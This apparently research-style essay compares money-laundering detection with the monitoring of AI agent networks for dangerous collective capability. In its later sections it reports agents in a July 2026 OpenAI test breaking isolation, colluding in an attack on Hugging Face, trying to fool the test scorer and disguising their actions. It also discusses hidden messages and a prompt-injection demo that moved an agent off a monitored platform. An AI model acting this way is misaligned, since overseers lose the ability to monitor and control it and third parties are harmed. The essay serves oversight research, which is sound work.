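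In a large network the same formula merges small groups, even when they are clearly distinct. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, identified this problem, which follows from a short calculation. Merging two groups with degrees d₁ and d₂ and l₁₂ links between them changes modularity by

ΔQ = l₁₂/L − d₁d₂/2L²

*Community detection in graphs* (2009) shows that when a single link joins two groups of equal total degree d, merging them raises the modularity score if d is below √(2L), where L is the number of links in the network. A group's total degree counts each of its internal links twice, once for each end. In a network of 10 million links, the threshold is about 4,472, so the method can merge groups that each have fewer than about 2,236 internal links. A group of ten agents is far below this limit, since it has at most 45.

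The method can treat two teams of ten agents as one even if only a single message passes between them. If everyone within each team talks to everyone else, this happens in any network with more than about 4,100 links. Each team has a total degree of 91, so in a network of 10 million links, about 0.0004 links would be expected between them by chance. One link is about 2,400 times that number, so the method merges the teams.

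One remedy is to multiply the second term of the formula by a resolution parameter, which favours smaller groups. Deprez and colleagues set it to 10 because the communities were otherwise too large, and they warn that the division can cut a laundering scheme in two. In the network of 10 million links, a setting of 10 would lower the limit only to about 700 internal links. Separating the two teams of ten would take a setting of about 2,400, which would break up larger groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that where groups differ widely in size, no setting avoids both merging the small ones and splitting the large ones. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) argues that giving links different weights can help.

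Other methods avoid the limit. The constant Potts model compares each group's density of links with a fixed density instead of the one expected by chance. For example, it might reward a group only for links beyond half of the possible number. Merging the two teams would then add one link and a hundred possible links, which lowers the score however large the rest of the network is. However, a fixed density can miss a team of ten that works through one coordinator, because the team has only nine of its 45 possible links, fewer than half. Pattern mining also avoids the limit because it examines only the surroundings of each account.

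### Learning from the neighbours

A graph neural network needs no list of shapes. It describes each account by a set of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of the accounts it deals with, a step called message passing. Suppose that the only number is the share of incoming money that an account pays out within two days. B, C and D pay out 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The bakery's staff pay out 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. E and J pay nothing out, and A and F have no incoming money to pass on, so all four start at 0. A simple rule for one round is

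new number = ½ × own number + ½ × average of the neighbours' numbers

E's neighbours average 0.95, so E's number moves to about 0.48. J's neighbours average 0.20, so J's number moves to 0.10. E, the launderer's collecting account, and J, the supermarket, started with the same number and the same pattern of connections, but their numbers differ after one round. After a second round, E's number also reflects A and G, which are two steps away.

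A real network uses many numbers per account. It learns its weights from labelled cases instead of fixing them at one half, and it applies a further function to the result so that it can learn more than simple averages. Mixing can also make an account with a suspiciously high number look innocent if its neighbours' numbers are low. B's number falls from 0.90 to 0.47 in the first round because its neighbours A, E and G start at 0, 0 and 0.10.

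### The Elliptic data

Most tests report a single figure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The bank software in the earlier example, with a precision of 20% and a recall of 50%, has an F1 of 0.29.

For years the standard test used Bitcoin, whose payments are public although the owners' names are not. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) released 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had identified who was behind some of them. It had labelled 2% as illicit, because the sender was, for example, a scam or a ransomware gang, and 21% as lawful, and left the other 77% unlabelled.

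Weber and colleagues trained detectors on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, reached an F1 of 0.79, with 96% precision and 67% recall. A graph neural network reached 0.63. Adding simple, handmade summaries of each transaction's neighbours had raised the random forest's F1 from 0.69 to 0.79. These summaries were more useful than what the neural network learned by itself.

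At snapshot 43, a dark market (an illegal online marketplace) suddenly closed. Every method then did badly, including a random forest that the researchers retrained after each snapshot with the correct answers. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) calculates that the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3%. One later snapshot contained only three illicit transactions among 960. Transactions as a whole looked much as before, so Maganti attributes the poor results mainly to the sudden rarity of illicit ones. The detectors' thresholds were still suited to the earlier, higher rate.

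Maganti also repeated the comparison under stricter rules, and a random forest again beat the best graph network, 0.82 to 0.69. In a separate experiment, replacing the real links with random ones raised a graph network's score from 0.29 to 0.38. Maganti's explanation is that illicit transactions mostly have lawful neighbours, so mixing them with their neighbours makes them look lawful, as happened to B above. That network was much weaker than the one that scored 0.69, and a better-trained one might have made use of the real links.

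Even the 0.82 is probably too high. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) describes an audit by Šafář and colleagues, which found that many of Elliptic's numbers summarise an address's activity up to a date after the end of the test, so the detectors had information from the future. Liang and colleagues then examined Elliptic++, an extension that labels 265,354 Bitcoin addresses, 5.4% of them illicit. Its standard test mixes addresses from the same periods into the training and test data. When they instead trained a random forest on addresses that first appeared by March 2017 and tested it on later ones, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.29. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, did equally well.

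Liang and colleagues also report an experiment by Khaleghpour and McKinney that isolated the graph's contribution. Graph measures calculated only from earlier payments had an average precision (precision averaged over all alert thresholds) of 0.05 by themselves. Elliptic's original numbers reached 0.54, and adding the graph measures to them made no difference.

More than 1,300 studies cite the two data sets, so a large literature may rest on inflated scores. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) presents a successor, Elliptic2, which labels groups of linked transactions. These groups are closer to what a monitor of agents would have to recognise.

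### Simulated banks

Banks rarely share payment records, and nobody knows how much laundering the records contain. Altman and colleagues at IBM therefore built AMLworld, a simulator in which people and companies earn, spend and pay wages while criminals launder the income from nine kinds of crime. The simulator tracks every illicit dollar, so every laundering payment is labelled. In the data sets it generated, between one in 1,750 and one in 807 payments is laundering.

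On a small data set in which 0.10% of payments were laundering, the best detector was XGBoost, with an F1 of 0.63. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and here it used counts of the graph patterns around each payment. A basic graph neural network scored 0.29 and a more advanced one 0.57. On data sets where the simulated criminals laundered less often, the best scores were only 0.27 for the small one and 0.24 for the large one.

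AMLworld also labels payments as laundering when simulated criminals use illicit money to pay staff or buy supplies. In the large data set with less laundering, about 81% of the laundering payments belong to none of the eight shapes, according to Deprez and colleagues' counts, so even a perfect search for those shapes would find fewer than one in five.

Newer graph networks do better. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested one that passes messages in both directions along each payment and updates its description of the payments as well as the accounts. On the small data set with 0.10% laundering, it reached an F1 of 0.68 on payments made after those it was trained on. Its average precision was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for XGBoost without information from the wider graph. Here the graph clearly helps, unlike in the Elliptic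 tests. But the gain over 2023 is smaller than that comparison suggests, because XGBoost with shape counts had already reached an F1 of 0.63.

Some higher scores come from easier tests. *Amatriciana* (Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.76 on data from IBM's simulator, but it splits accounts between training and testing without regard to date, much as the standard Elliptic++ test does. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.90 on payments from its own simulator, 0.16% of which are laundering.

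How much depends on the simulator is plain from *TransXion* (2026), which ran the same two tree-building programs on four sets of simulated payments.

| Simulated data | F1 of XGBoost | F1 of LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| AMLworld | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| SAML-D | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| TransXion | 0.24 | 0.14 |

XGBoost seems to almost solve the task on one simulator but does poorly on the other three, and the ranking of the two programs reverses on SAML-D. A program's score on one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another, and even weaker evidence of how it would do at a real bank.

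### Project Hertha

Most tests so far assume a detector that can see the whole network. *Project Hertha*, published in June 2025, measured how much that view adds to what banks already know. The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England simulated eight banks with 1.8 million accounts and a year of payments. A generative AI model trained on anonymised bank records produced the ordinary payments. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice, so that 1% of the accounts were illicit.

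Each bank could see everything its own customers did, including cash deposits. The payment system could see transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each one and coded identifiers for the two accounts. The team trained the detectors to find seven of the typologies using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months. It withheld the other three typologies from training to test how well the detectors found schemes for which they had no examples. Every detector flagged 1% of accounts.

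| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typologies in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New typologies | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The detectors flagged as many accounts as were illicit, so precision equals recall in this test. The banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and 56% of their alerts were wrong. The network view raised recall by five percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. To get this gain, each bank had to feed the payment system's risk score into its own model and learn when to rely on it. Banks that used the payment system's score in place of their own did worse than they had alone.

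The benefit was greatest for schemes that spread across many accounts and banks, and small or absent where criminals used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. Average precision was above 90% for one typology and about 1% for another. A deep-learning model that used the raw sequence of transactions raised the payment system's average precision from 40% to 46% overall, and from 10% to 23% on new typologies.

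The BIS Innovation Hub also compared supervised detectors, which learn from labelled cases, with unsupervised ones, which look for unusual accounts. Using the payment system's data, the supervised detector found 39% of illicit accounts and the unsupervised one found 6%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found 1% of the illicit ones, so the unsupervised detector did better than chance, but between 92% and 95% of its alerts were wrong because most unusual behaviour is innocent.

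This is the project's most worrying result for monitoring agents, because banks have decades of confirmed laundering cases and nobody has a comparable record of dangerous agent groups. A first monitor would have to search for anomalies or learn from simulated examples, two of the options the BIS Innovation Hub lists for a payment system that starts without labelled cases.

The supervised detector's 31% on new typologies suggests that examples of some schemes help to find similar ones. One of the three new typologies was a stack, and the training data already contained a different stack. All three shared warning signs with schemes the detector had seen, such as large cash deposits, money that moved on quickly, or repeated large dealings with the same people. A scheme with an unfamiliar shape and unfamiliar signs would probably be harder to find.

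The project also measured how precision and recall change with the number of alerts. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of them were illicit, but the project's figures imply that this caught only about a tenth of all illicit accounts. Flagging 10,000 accounts caught 51% of the illicit ones, but 73% of the alerts were wrong. A bank with few investigators might reasonably choose the short list, because every launderer it catches is a gain. With dangerous agent groups, missing one could matter more than catching many, which gives the operator a reason to accept the longer list's false alarms.

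The simulation left out company accounts and payments between businesses. Companies produce many of the lawful fan-ins and fan-outs in a real network, so the test data contained fewer innocent accounts that resemble a launderer's, such as the bakery's, than real data would. The precision figures are therefore probably too high.

### From a test score to live use

The main advantage of a simulator is that it gives the true number of launderers, whereas real labels cover only the cases that someone has recognised. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers among its customers and investigators know of 400. A detector trained on the known cases flags 320 of them, but only 60 of the other 600. Its recall is 80% when measured against the labels, but its true recall is 38%, which nobody at the bank can calculate. Elliptic's data have this weakness because three-quarters of the transactions have no label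 and the tests leave them out.

However, a simulator contains only the crimes that its designers thought of. Altman and colleagues checked AMLworld against records from an Italian bank, in which researchers had found that about one payment in 21,000 belonged to a gather-scatter or scatter-gather. AMLworld's large data set has almost exactly the same proportion. This is evidence that the simulator produces those two shapes at a realistic rate, but it cannot confirm that the simulated criminals behave like real ones in other ways, because the Italian researchers had searched only for those two shapes. Simulated launderers also do not change their methods when a detector starts to catch them.

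Such tests are still useful for comparing methods on equal terms and for finding what a method cannot do. In *Project Hertha*, the detector had complete labels and faced criminals who did not adapt, yet it missed half of the illicit accounts. A live system with fewer labels and more adaptable opponents is unlikely to do better with the same information. A high score is much less trustworthy, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.29 on Elliptic++ shows.

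To measure recall in live use, a bank would have to investigate a random sample of the accounts its software did not flag, as thoroughly as it investigates alerts. If one account in a hundred is illicit, the bank would need about a hundred investigations to find each missed launderer. A monitor of agents could take less work to test. Researchers could assemble a team of agents that has already broken into a cyber range, run it under supervision inside a real network of agents, and see whether the monitor detects the team.

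## Whether dangerous capability would show in an interaction graph

Laundering leaves a trail because the money has to move. Agents that combine their abilities usually have to exchange something too, such as tasks, files or messages. But agents on harmless teams exchange the same things, and premise 2 requires dangerous groups to differ from harmless ones in a way a monitor can recognise.

### The proposed warning signs

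Tomašev and colleagues name several signs that a group of agents may be approaching general intelligence, and most of them would also apply to a narrower danger such as hacking. They give no formulas, so the measures below are one simple way to compute each sign.

| Warning sign | A simple measure | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence core | the share of members' messages that stay inside the cluster, and the overlap in membership from week to week | the interaction graph |
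| Jump in problem-solving | the group's success rate on a fixed set of tasks, compared with last month's | test results |
| Resource accumulation | the cluster's share of all the computing power or money in the network | computing and payment records |
| Rising task difficulty | the hardest task that the group completes in four attempts out of five, in hours of skilled human work | results on tasks of known difficulty |
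| Abrupt change in behaviour | the distance between an agent's answers to the same questions at two dates | the ability to question the agents |

Suppose that seven agents send 900 messages in a week, 810 of them to one another, so their internal share is 90%. The next week, a new agent replaces one of them. Six of the eight agents that were in the cluster in either week were in it both weeks, so the overlap is 75%. A monitor could flag every cluster that keeps its internal share above 80% and its overlap above 70% for a month, but this rule would also flag many ordinary software teams.

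Tomašev and colleagues consider a jump in problem-solving especially important if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more. Combining these signs makes sense because each one alone can have an innocent explanation. If a group goes from solving 30 of 100 tasks to solving 55 of 100, chance is an unlikely cause (p < 0.001), but the owner may have switched to a newer model.

Of the five signs, a monitor can compute only the intelligence core from just the interaction graph. Resource accumulation also requires records of who holds what, and the other three require test results or answers from the agents.

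For detecting abrupt changes in behaviour, Tomašev and colleagues cite a statistical test from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025). The test is designed for agents whose inner workings the monitor cannot see. The monitor asks an agent the same questions many times on each of two dates. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. The monitor averages the numbers for each date and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the two dates many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

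Suppose an agent's answers to one question are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in March and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in April, so the averages are 0.6 apart. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six answers to each month, and two of them put the averages 0.6 apart, so p = 0.10. With four equally well separated answers in each month, p falls to 2 in 70, or about 0.03. The test therefore needs many answers, and Bridgeford and Helm collected 25 per question. Their full method also places all the agents on a common map before measuring distances.

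Bridgeford and Helm tried their test on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. Every agent used the same small language model and had access to one member's tweets up to a given date. Each answered 100 questions on each of three topics at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. On public health, the largest changes came in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers about sweets and chocolate showed no such pattern. In simulations, the test flagged between 5% and 10% of agents that had not changed, although they had set it to flag 5%.

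The experiment also shows how much the results depend on the questions, because a monitor that had asked only about chocolate would have missed the pandemic. Bridgeford and Helm add that the test detects a change without identifying the cause. Dangerous groups pose a further difficulty because a group can become more capable while most of its members stay the same. If a better Planner joins the team that writes financial reports, the Searcher, Reader and Analyst will answer every question as they did before. Bridgeford and Helm offer a less demanding version for whole groups, but it too compares the members' separate answers and does not measure what they can do together.

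### Two teams with the same graph

Consider two hypothetical teams of seven agents. One is planning a conference and the other is preparing to break into a company's network.

| Agent | Linked to | Conference team | Break-in team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the others | assigns the work | assigns the work |
| 2 | 1, 3 | lists possible venues | lists the company's exposed computers |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | checks each venue's size and price | checks each computer for flaws |
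| 4 | 1, 3 | negotiates with the best venue | tries to get in through the best flaw |
| 5 | 1, 6 | invites speakers | writes deceptive emails to staff |
| 6 | 1, 5 | books travel | rents servers |
| 7 | 1 | keeps the schedule | keeps the schedule |

Each team has nine of the 21 possible links. If the teams also send equally many messages at the same times, any score a monitor calculates from the graph must be the same for both, whatever algorithm it uses, because the input is the same. This includes modularity, the scatter-gather score and the output of a graph neural network.

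In the small payment network, timing distinguished the launderer from the bakery because only the launderer needed to move the money on quickly. Nobody has identified a comparable constraint that would apply to agents carrying out a break-in but not to agents organising a conference. Both jobs need a division of labour, a coordinator and frequent reports.

The graph could still be useful despite this example. Real teams are rarely identical, and a shape could be more common among dangerous teams without being unique to them. If a certain shape appeared in the graphs of 60% of dangerous teams and 20% of harmless ones, finding it would triple the odds that a team was dangerous. But nobody has measured either percentage for any shape.

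To tell the two teams apart, a monitor needs information about message content, the agents' skills or the results of their work. Content is the most direct evidence, since one team writes about hotels and the other about software flaws, but it shows what a team is doing rather than what it could do. Skills are less help if all fourteen agents are copies of one strong general model. The conference team might then also be able to break into the company if someone asked it to. If so, it would be just as dangerous by the definition of collective capability.

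### What measured agent networks look like

The best-studied network of AI agents is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened in January 2026, where agents write the posts and comments and humans mostly watch. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected the forum's first three and a half days of activity and drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first replied to the second. The graph had 5,981 agents and 70,145 links.

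The graph's overall structure resembled that of a human social network. Agents in the main connected part were an average of 2.91 steps apart, slightly fewer than on Facebook in the early 2010s. Agents that replied to the same agent often replied to each other too. A community-detection program divided the graph into 14 clusters, with a modularity of 0.30. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers a much larger sample of about 185,000 active agents and 19 million comments, also reports many of the statistical patterns found in human forums.

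However, the agents hardly talked to each other. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that only about 20% of links ran in both directions, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the graph with random graphs in which each agent has the same number of links. Moltbook had fewer connected groups of three than the random graphs, whereas teamwork would usually produce more.

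In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) searched 30 days of Moltbook data for coordination. They counted an episode whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and found 5,479 episodes around posts. These involved about nine agents each and lasted four minutes on average. Other reasonable thresholds gave between 2,058 and 7,485 episodes. When they excluded activity linked to accounts known to help run the platform, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375. They stress that coordination is not malicious in itself, since fans of the same topic can produce the same burst of activity.

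None of this activity seems to have produced a collective capability. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave tasks to Moltbook's population, which had passed two million agents by April, and found that it did worse than single frontier models. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly concludes that population size and the volume and density of interaction are poor signs of social maturity. A monitor that looked for large, busy clusters would have raised false alarms about Moltbook. These studies cover only the first months of 2026, and agents soon showed they could cooperate much more closely.

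In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR judged that the agents reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some of their experiments required one agent to risk failing its own task to get information for the others. The group never achieved its main aim of fooling the program that scored the test, and METR says the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge. Even so, this is the clearest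 known case of a harmful capability surplus outside a planned experiment.

Any link in a graph of these messages would have been cause for alarm, because there should have been none. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. One agent later issued about a tenth of all work assignments. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares this case with an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to an abandoned wiki that had received about twenty in the preceding decade. In both cases, a monitor recording the right channel would only have had to detect unexpected contact, without recognising a dangerous pattern of links.

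So premise 2 is most plausible where an operator knows which links should exist, as a company may for its own agents. It is much weaker on an open network, where new contacts between strangers are normal. Even in the July case, the links alone would not have shown the group's purpose. In the first hours, most messages were about solutions to the agents' assigned tasks. By July 10 most were about deceiving the scorer, and on the afternoon of July 11 about 60% were about the attack. Traffic also peaked that day, but a rush to finish legitimate work could have produced the same peak.

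### Measuring coordination directly

Some researchers have looked for coordination in what agents do rather than in who contacts whom. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

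If the target is 50 and every agent says 6, the total is 60. If they all respond by dropping to 4, the total is 40, and the group can swing back and forth forever. To succeed, some agents have to adjust while others hold steady. One of Riedl's measures of such complementary behaviour is

score = I(V now; V next) − [ I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next) ]

V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, and I again measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The score is positive if the group's present error reveals more about its future error than the sum of what each guess reveals about it separately.

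Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 at random, and V records whether the digits match. If V stays the same in the next round, its current value gives one bit of information about its next value. Either digit alone gives no information about the next V, because the other digit is random, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Now suppose the agents always write the same digit as each other, and V is that digit. Each agent alone predicts the next V perfectly, so the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Agents that only copy each other therefore get a low score, however similar their behaviour looks.

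Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three sets of instructions, and compared the scores with those from shuffled data. Under all three sets, the groups taken together showed more complementary behaviour than chance would produce. Only groups whose agents were given personalities and told to think about what the others might do also settled into a stable pattern aimed at the target, but their success rate was not significantly higher. Complementary behaviour predicted success only when the agents' guesses also carried overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the agents shared a goal.

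These agents coordinated without messaging one another, so a graph of their messages would have had ten nodes and no links, though their shared feedback would count as a shared resource if the monitor recorded it. Moltbook, by contrast, has a dense graph but almost no joint work.

Riedl's measure cannot yet replace the graph. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a statistically significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence appears only when hundreds of groups are pooled, whereas a monitor has to judge one group at a time. The calculation also needs a numerical record of every agent's actions and a known goal to measure them against, which ordinary agent traffic does not provide.

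A high score would not prove a capability surplus either. One agent could win the guessing game by halving the range of possible numbers after each answer, and Riedl did not set out to show that groups beat single agents. The measure is more useful for checking explanations of a team's success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests before anyone attributes that success to more than the sum of the team's parts.

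### An ability can exist without any act

With a customer's full history and enough time, a bank's investigator can in principle establish whether the customer laundered money. But the full history of a group of agents might not show what the group could do, because a group can have a capability it has never used. If it has only been given easy tasks, for example, its history may not show whether it could do harder ones.

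This is a problem for the proposed signs, because a monitor that tracks the hardest task a group has completed measures only what the group's users have asked for. If the conference team could also break into networks, its measured difficulty would stay at the level of booking hotels until somebody gave it a different job, and would then rise at the same time as the danger.

An interaction graph cannot show a dangerous group whose members have not yet interacted. The Mapper, Finder and Keeper in the earlier example might each be for hire on a marketplace and never have dealt with one another. The graph would show three unconnected agents, but a customer could hire all three and combine them in minutes. To find such combinations in advance, a monitor would need a register of agents' skills and would have to search through the possible teams, and 100 agents can form 161,700 trios.

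Alerts also become harder to verify. If the monitor flags a group that never harms anyone, the alert could be a false alarm or a correct warning about an unused ability. A true case has to be defined as a group that would succeed at the harmful task if assigned it, and only a test can establish that. But finding such a group makes it possible to act before there is a victim, which a bank looking for laundered money cannot do.

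### Training a detector without past cases

Banks have confirmed cases to learn from. In *Project Hertha*, 39% of illicit accounts were found with such labels and 6% without them. The public record on dangerous groups of agents contains little beyond the two incidents that Simon compares. Both involved OpenAI's agents and, as Simon notes, they share a development context, so they are not independent examples. A detector trained on them might learn patterns specific to one company's models.

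Indirect labels are easier to find but don't measure dangerous capability. Mukherjee and colleagues marked Moltbook posts as suspicious if the platform had flagged them as spam and several agents had reacted to them within minutes. They warn that these labels include false positives and false negatives and that no human has checked them. A detector that learned them perfectly would predict which busy posts get flagged as spam, which has little to do with whether a group of agents could break into a computer network.

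Simulation could supply as many examples as a detector needs. It is also more realistic for agents than for launderers, because a simulated team can run the same AI models as a real one, whereas a simulated launderer is a program imitating a person. Riedl's 600 groups show that experiments on that scale are feasible. But researchers choose the tasks, tools and team structure, and a detector may learn patterns specific to those choices. The examples would also go out of date as new models appear, perhaps within months.

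Supervised exercises inside a live network would supply more realistic examples and could also measure a monitor's recall. Each exercise takes time and needs tight security, so there would be few of them. If a monitor found all 20 teams in 20 exercises, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level, and that figure would apply only to teams like the ones the researchers had built.

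Harmless but highly capable teams are the safest source of examples. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem left a detailed record of a group doing what no member could have done alone in the same time. A detector trained on such teams might recognise effective teamwork, which would help narrow the search. But these teams worked openly for one company, with good tools and a shared database. A criminal group might have none of these features, so the detector could miss it while flagging well-run research projects.

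### Reading the messages and testing the group

The main reply to these objections is that agents are easier to investigate than bank customers. A payment record usually contains an amount, a date and two accounts, but little about why the money moved. Agents often explain their actions in ordinary language, in their messages and sometimes in a written record of their reasoning. A monitor with access can read both.

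METR's investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning. From these they could establish what the agents were trying to do, who assigned work to whom, and that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their instructions before joining it. The links between agents could not have shown any of this on their own.

Reading the transcripts was expensive and not fully reliable. Over six days the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, partly for experiments. They had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions. All the disguised actions that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed better-disguised ones. Reid and colleagues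 warn that agents may also hide messages inside innocent-looking text, or drift into ways of communicating that people cannot follow. A monitor that relies on reading would then lose its main advantage over a bank.

Testing a group depends less on what its members write. Li and colleagues tested groups on Moltbook using agents that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. They compared the group's result with the best an individual could achieve, a comparison similar to the one that defines a capability surplus. The hardest tasks were expert-level exam questions. Easier ones required agents to combine facts from several contributors, and the simplest required them only to continue a count. Most posts got no reply, even when the task was counting.

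A group that does poorly on such a test may still be capable. Li and colleagues found that agents that responded often combined the scattered facts correctly, so the main obstacle was that few took part. The same agents might do far better if an owner instructed them to cooperate. This seriously limits the test's use for safety monitoring, because a group could pass as harmless by ignoring it.

A more demanding test would use copies of the suspected agents in a sealed environment. The tester would give the same cyber range exercise to the group and then to each member alone, which would measure the surplus directly. The graph would only have to suggest which groups to test. The test could show whether both, one or neither of the two teams of seven could break into a network. The result would depend on the copies having the originals' memories, tools and instructions. A company could arrange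 that for its own agents, but an outsider would need the owner's help.

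## Who could see enough of the network

Premise 3 is that someone can see enough of the links between agents to find a dangerous group. A company that owns every agent can do this, but when the group's members run on different companies' systems, each company has only part of the record.

### The arithmetic of partial sight

Suppose a monitor covers a share s of all agents, and links join agents at random. The monitor covers both ends of a link with probability s × s, and neither end with probability (1 − s) × (1 − s). The shares of links it can see are therefore

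both ends: s²

at least one end: 1 − (1 − s)²

A monitor that covers 30% of agents sees both ends of 9% of links and at least one end of 51%. To see both ends of half the links, it would have to cover about 71% of agents.

A monitor that sees only one end of a link learns much less than one that sees both. It can tell that one of its agents sent a file to a stranger, and can perhaps read the file, but it does not know what the stranger can do or whom the stranger deals with next.

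Whole groups are harder to see than single links. With 30% coverage, the monitor would see at least one member of a five-agent group 83% of the time, but all five only 0.24% of the time.

These figures assume that owners choose a provider for each agent at random. If most owners instead build a whole team with one provider, a provider with 30% of agents will see close to 30% of teams in full. An owner with something to hide could put each agent with a different provider, so that no provider sees both ends of any link. Coverage also depends on which agent is monitored. In the seven-agent break-in team described earlier, the coordinator takes part in six of the nine links, so monitoring only the coordinator would show one end of 67% of the links. Monitoring one member chosen at random would show one end of 29% on average.

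Providers can see much more of the network if they pool their records. Suppose three providers run 40%, 30% and 20% of all agents, and the remaining 10% run on private computers. Working separately, the providers see both ends of 16%, 9% and 4% of links, or 29% in total. If they pool their records, they cover 90% of agents and see both ends of 81% of links. The added links all connect agents at different providers. To match the two halves of such a link, both providers' records need something in common, such as the ID that A2A gives each task.

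### Who holds the records

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent and the systems they run on. It can log everything, as long as it remembers to include the shared documents and calendars through which agents affect one another by accident.

On a shared platform, each organisation keeps its own logs, and by default these do not fit together, so if something goes wrong, nobody can follow the chain of events from one company's agent to another's. Reid and colleagues propose fixing this with shared identities and a tamper-evident log, much as Tomašev and colleagues do for their market. Each participant would also sign the record of its own agents' actions, which does not prove that the record is true but commits the participant to that version. The agreement can also oblige members to send monitoring data to the platform's operator.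 The operator could then notice, for example, that several supposedly independent sellers' agents were raising prices in step, and suspend them.

Agents can leave a platform without their owners' knowledge. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The platform's records would have stopped when that conversation began.

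Platform monitoring works because the operator carries the traffic and can make logging a condition of entry. Nobody on the open internet can do either. A company can tell its own agents to deal only with counterparties that meet certain standards, but it still cannot see what strangers' agents do with one another. Volunteers could combine their records. By the formula above, if the owners of 30% of agents joined, the pool would contain both ends of 9% of links.

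Tomašev and colleagues would avoid the third setting as far as possible. They want agent markets separated from the open internet, with vetted gateways controlling access to outside data. Each gateway could also record what passes through it. This could work for owners who want to trade in such a market, but owners who prefer to avoid the gateways would have to be kept from any contact with those inside, or some links would again go unrecorded. Tomašev and colleagues accept that centralised oversight of large agent systems may not be possible.

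### Five possible observers

Several kinds of company already handle part of what agents do.

| Observer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the text that enters and leaves its models | agents that use other companies' models or downloaded ones |
| Cloud company | who rents which machines, how much computing they use, where their traffic goes | usually, the content of the traffic |
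| Agent platform | messages, tasks and files on the platform | contacts elsewhere |
| Payment firm | payer, payee, amount and time | links that involve no payment |
| Identity registry | which agents exist and who owns them | what the agents do, and agents that never registered |

Model providers can see the most. A message usually affects an agent's behavior only if it enters the model's input, so the provider can record it even if the agents exchanged it over a private channel. METR could reconstruct the attack of July 2026 in such detail because OpenAI ran all the agents involved and had kept their messages and transcripts. Ordinary customers' agents are harder to follow because some business contracts limit what a provider may keep, and a provider that has the text of a message may still not know which agent sent it or whose agent it was.

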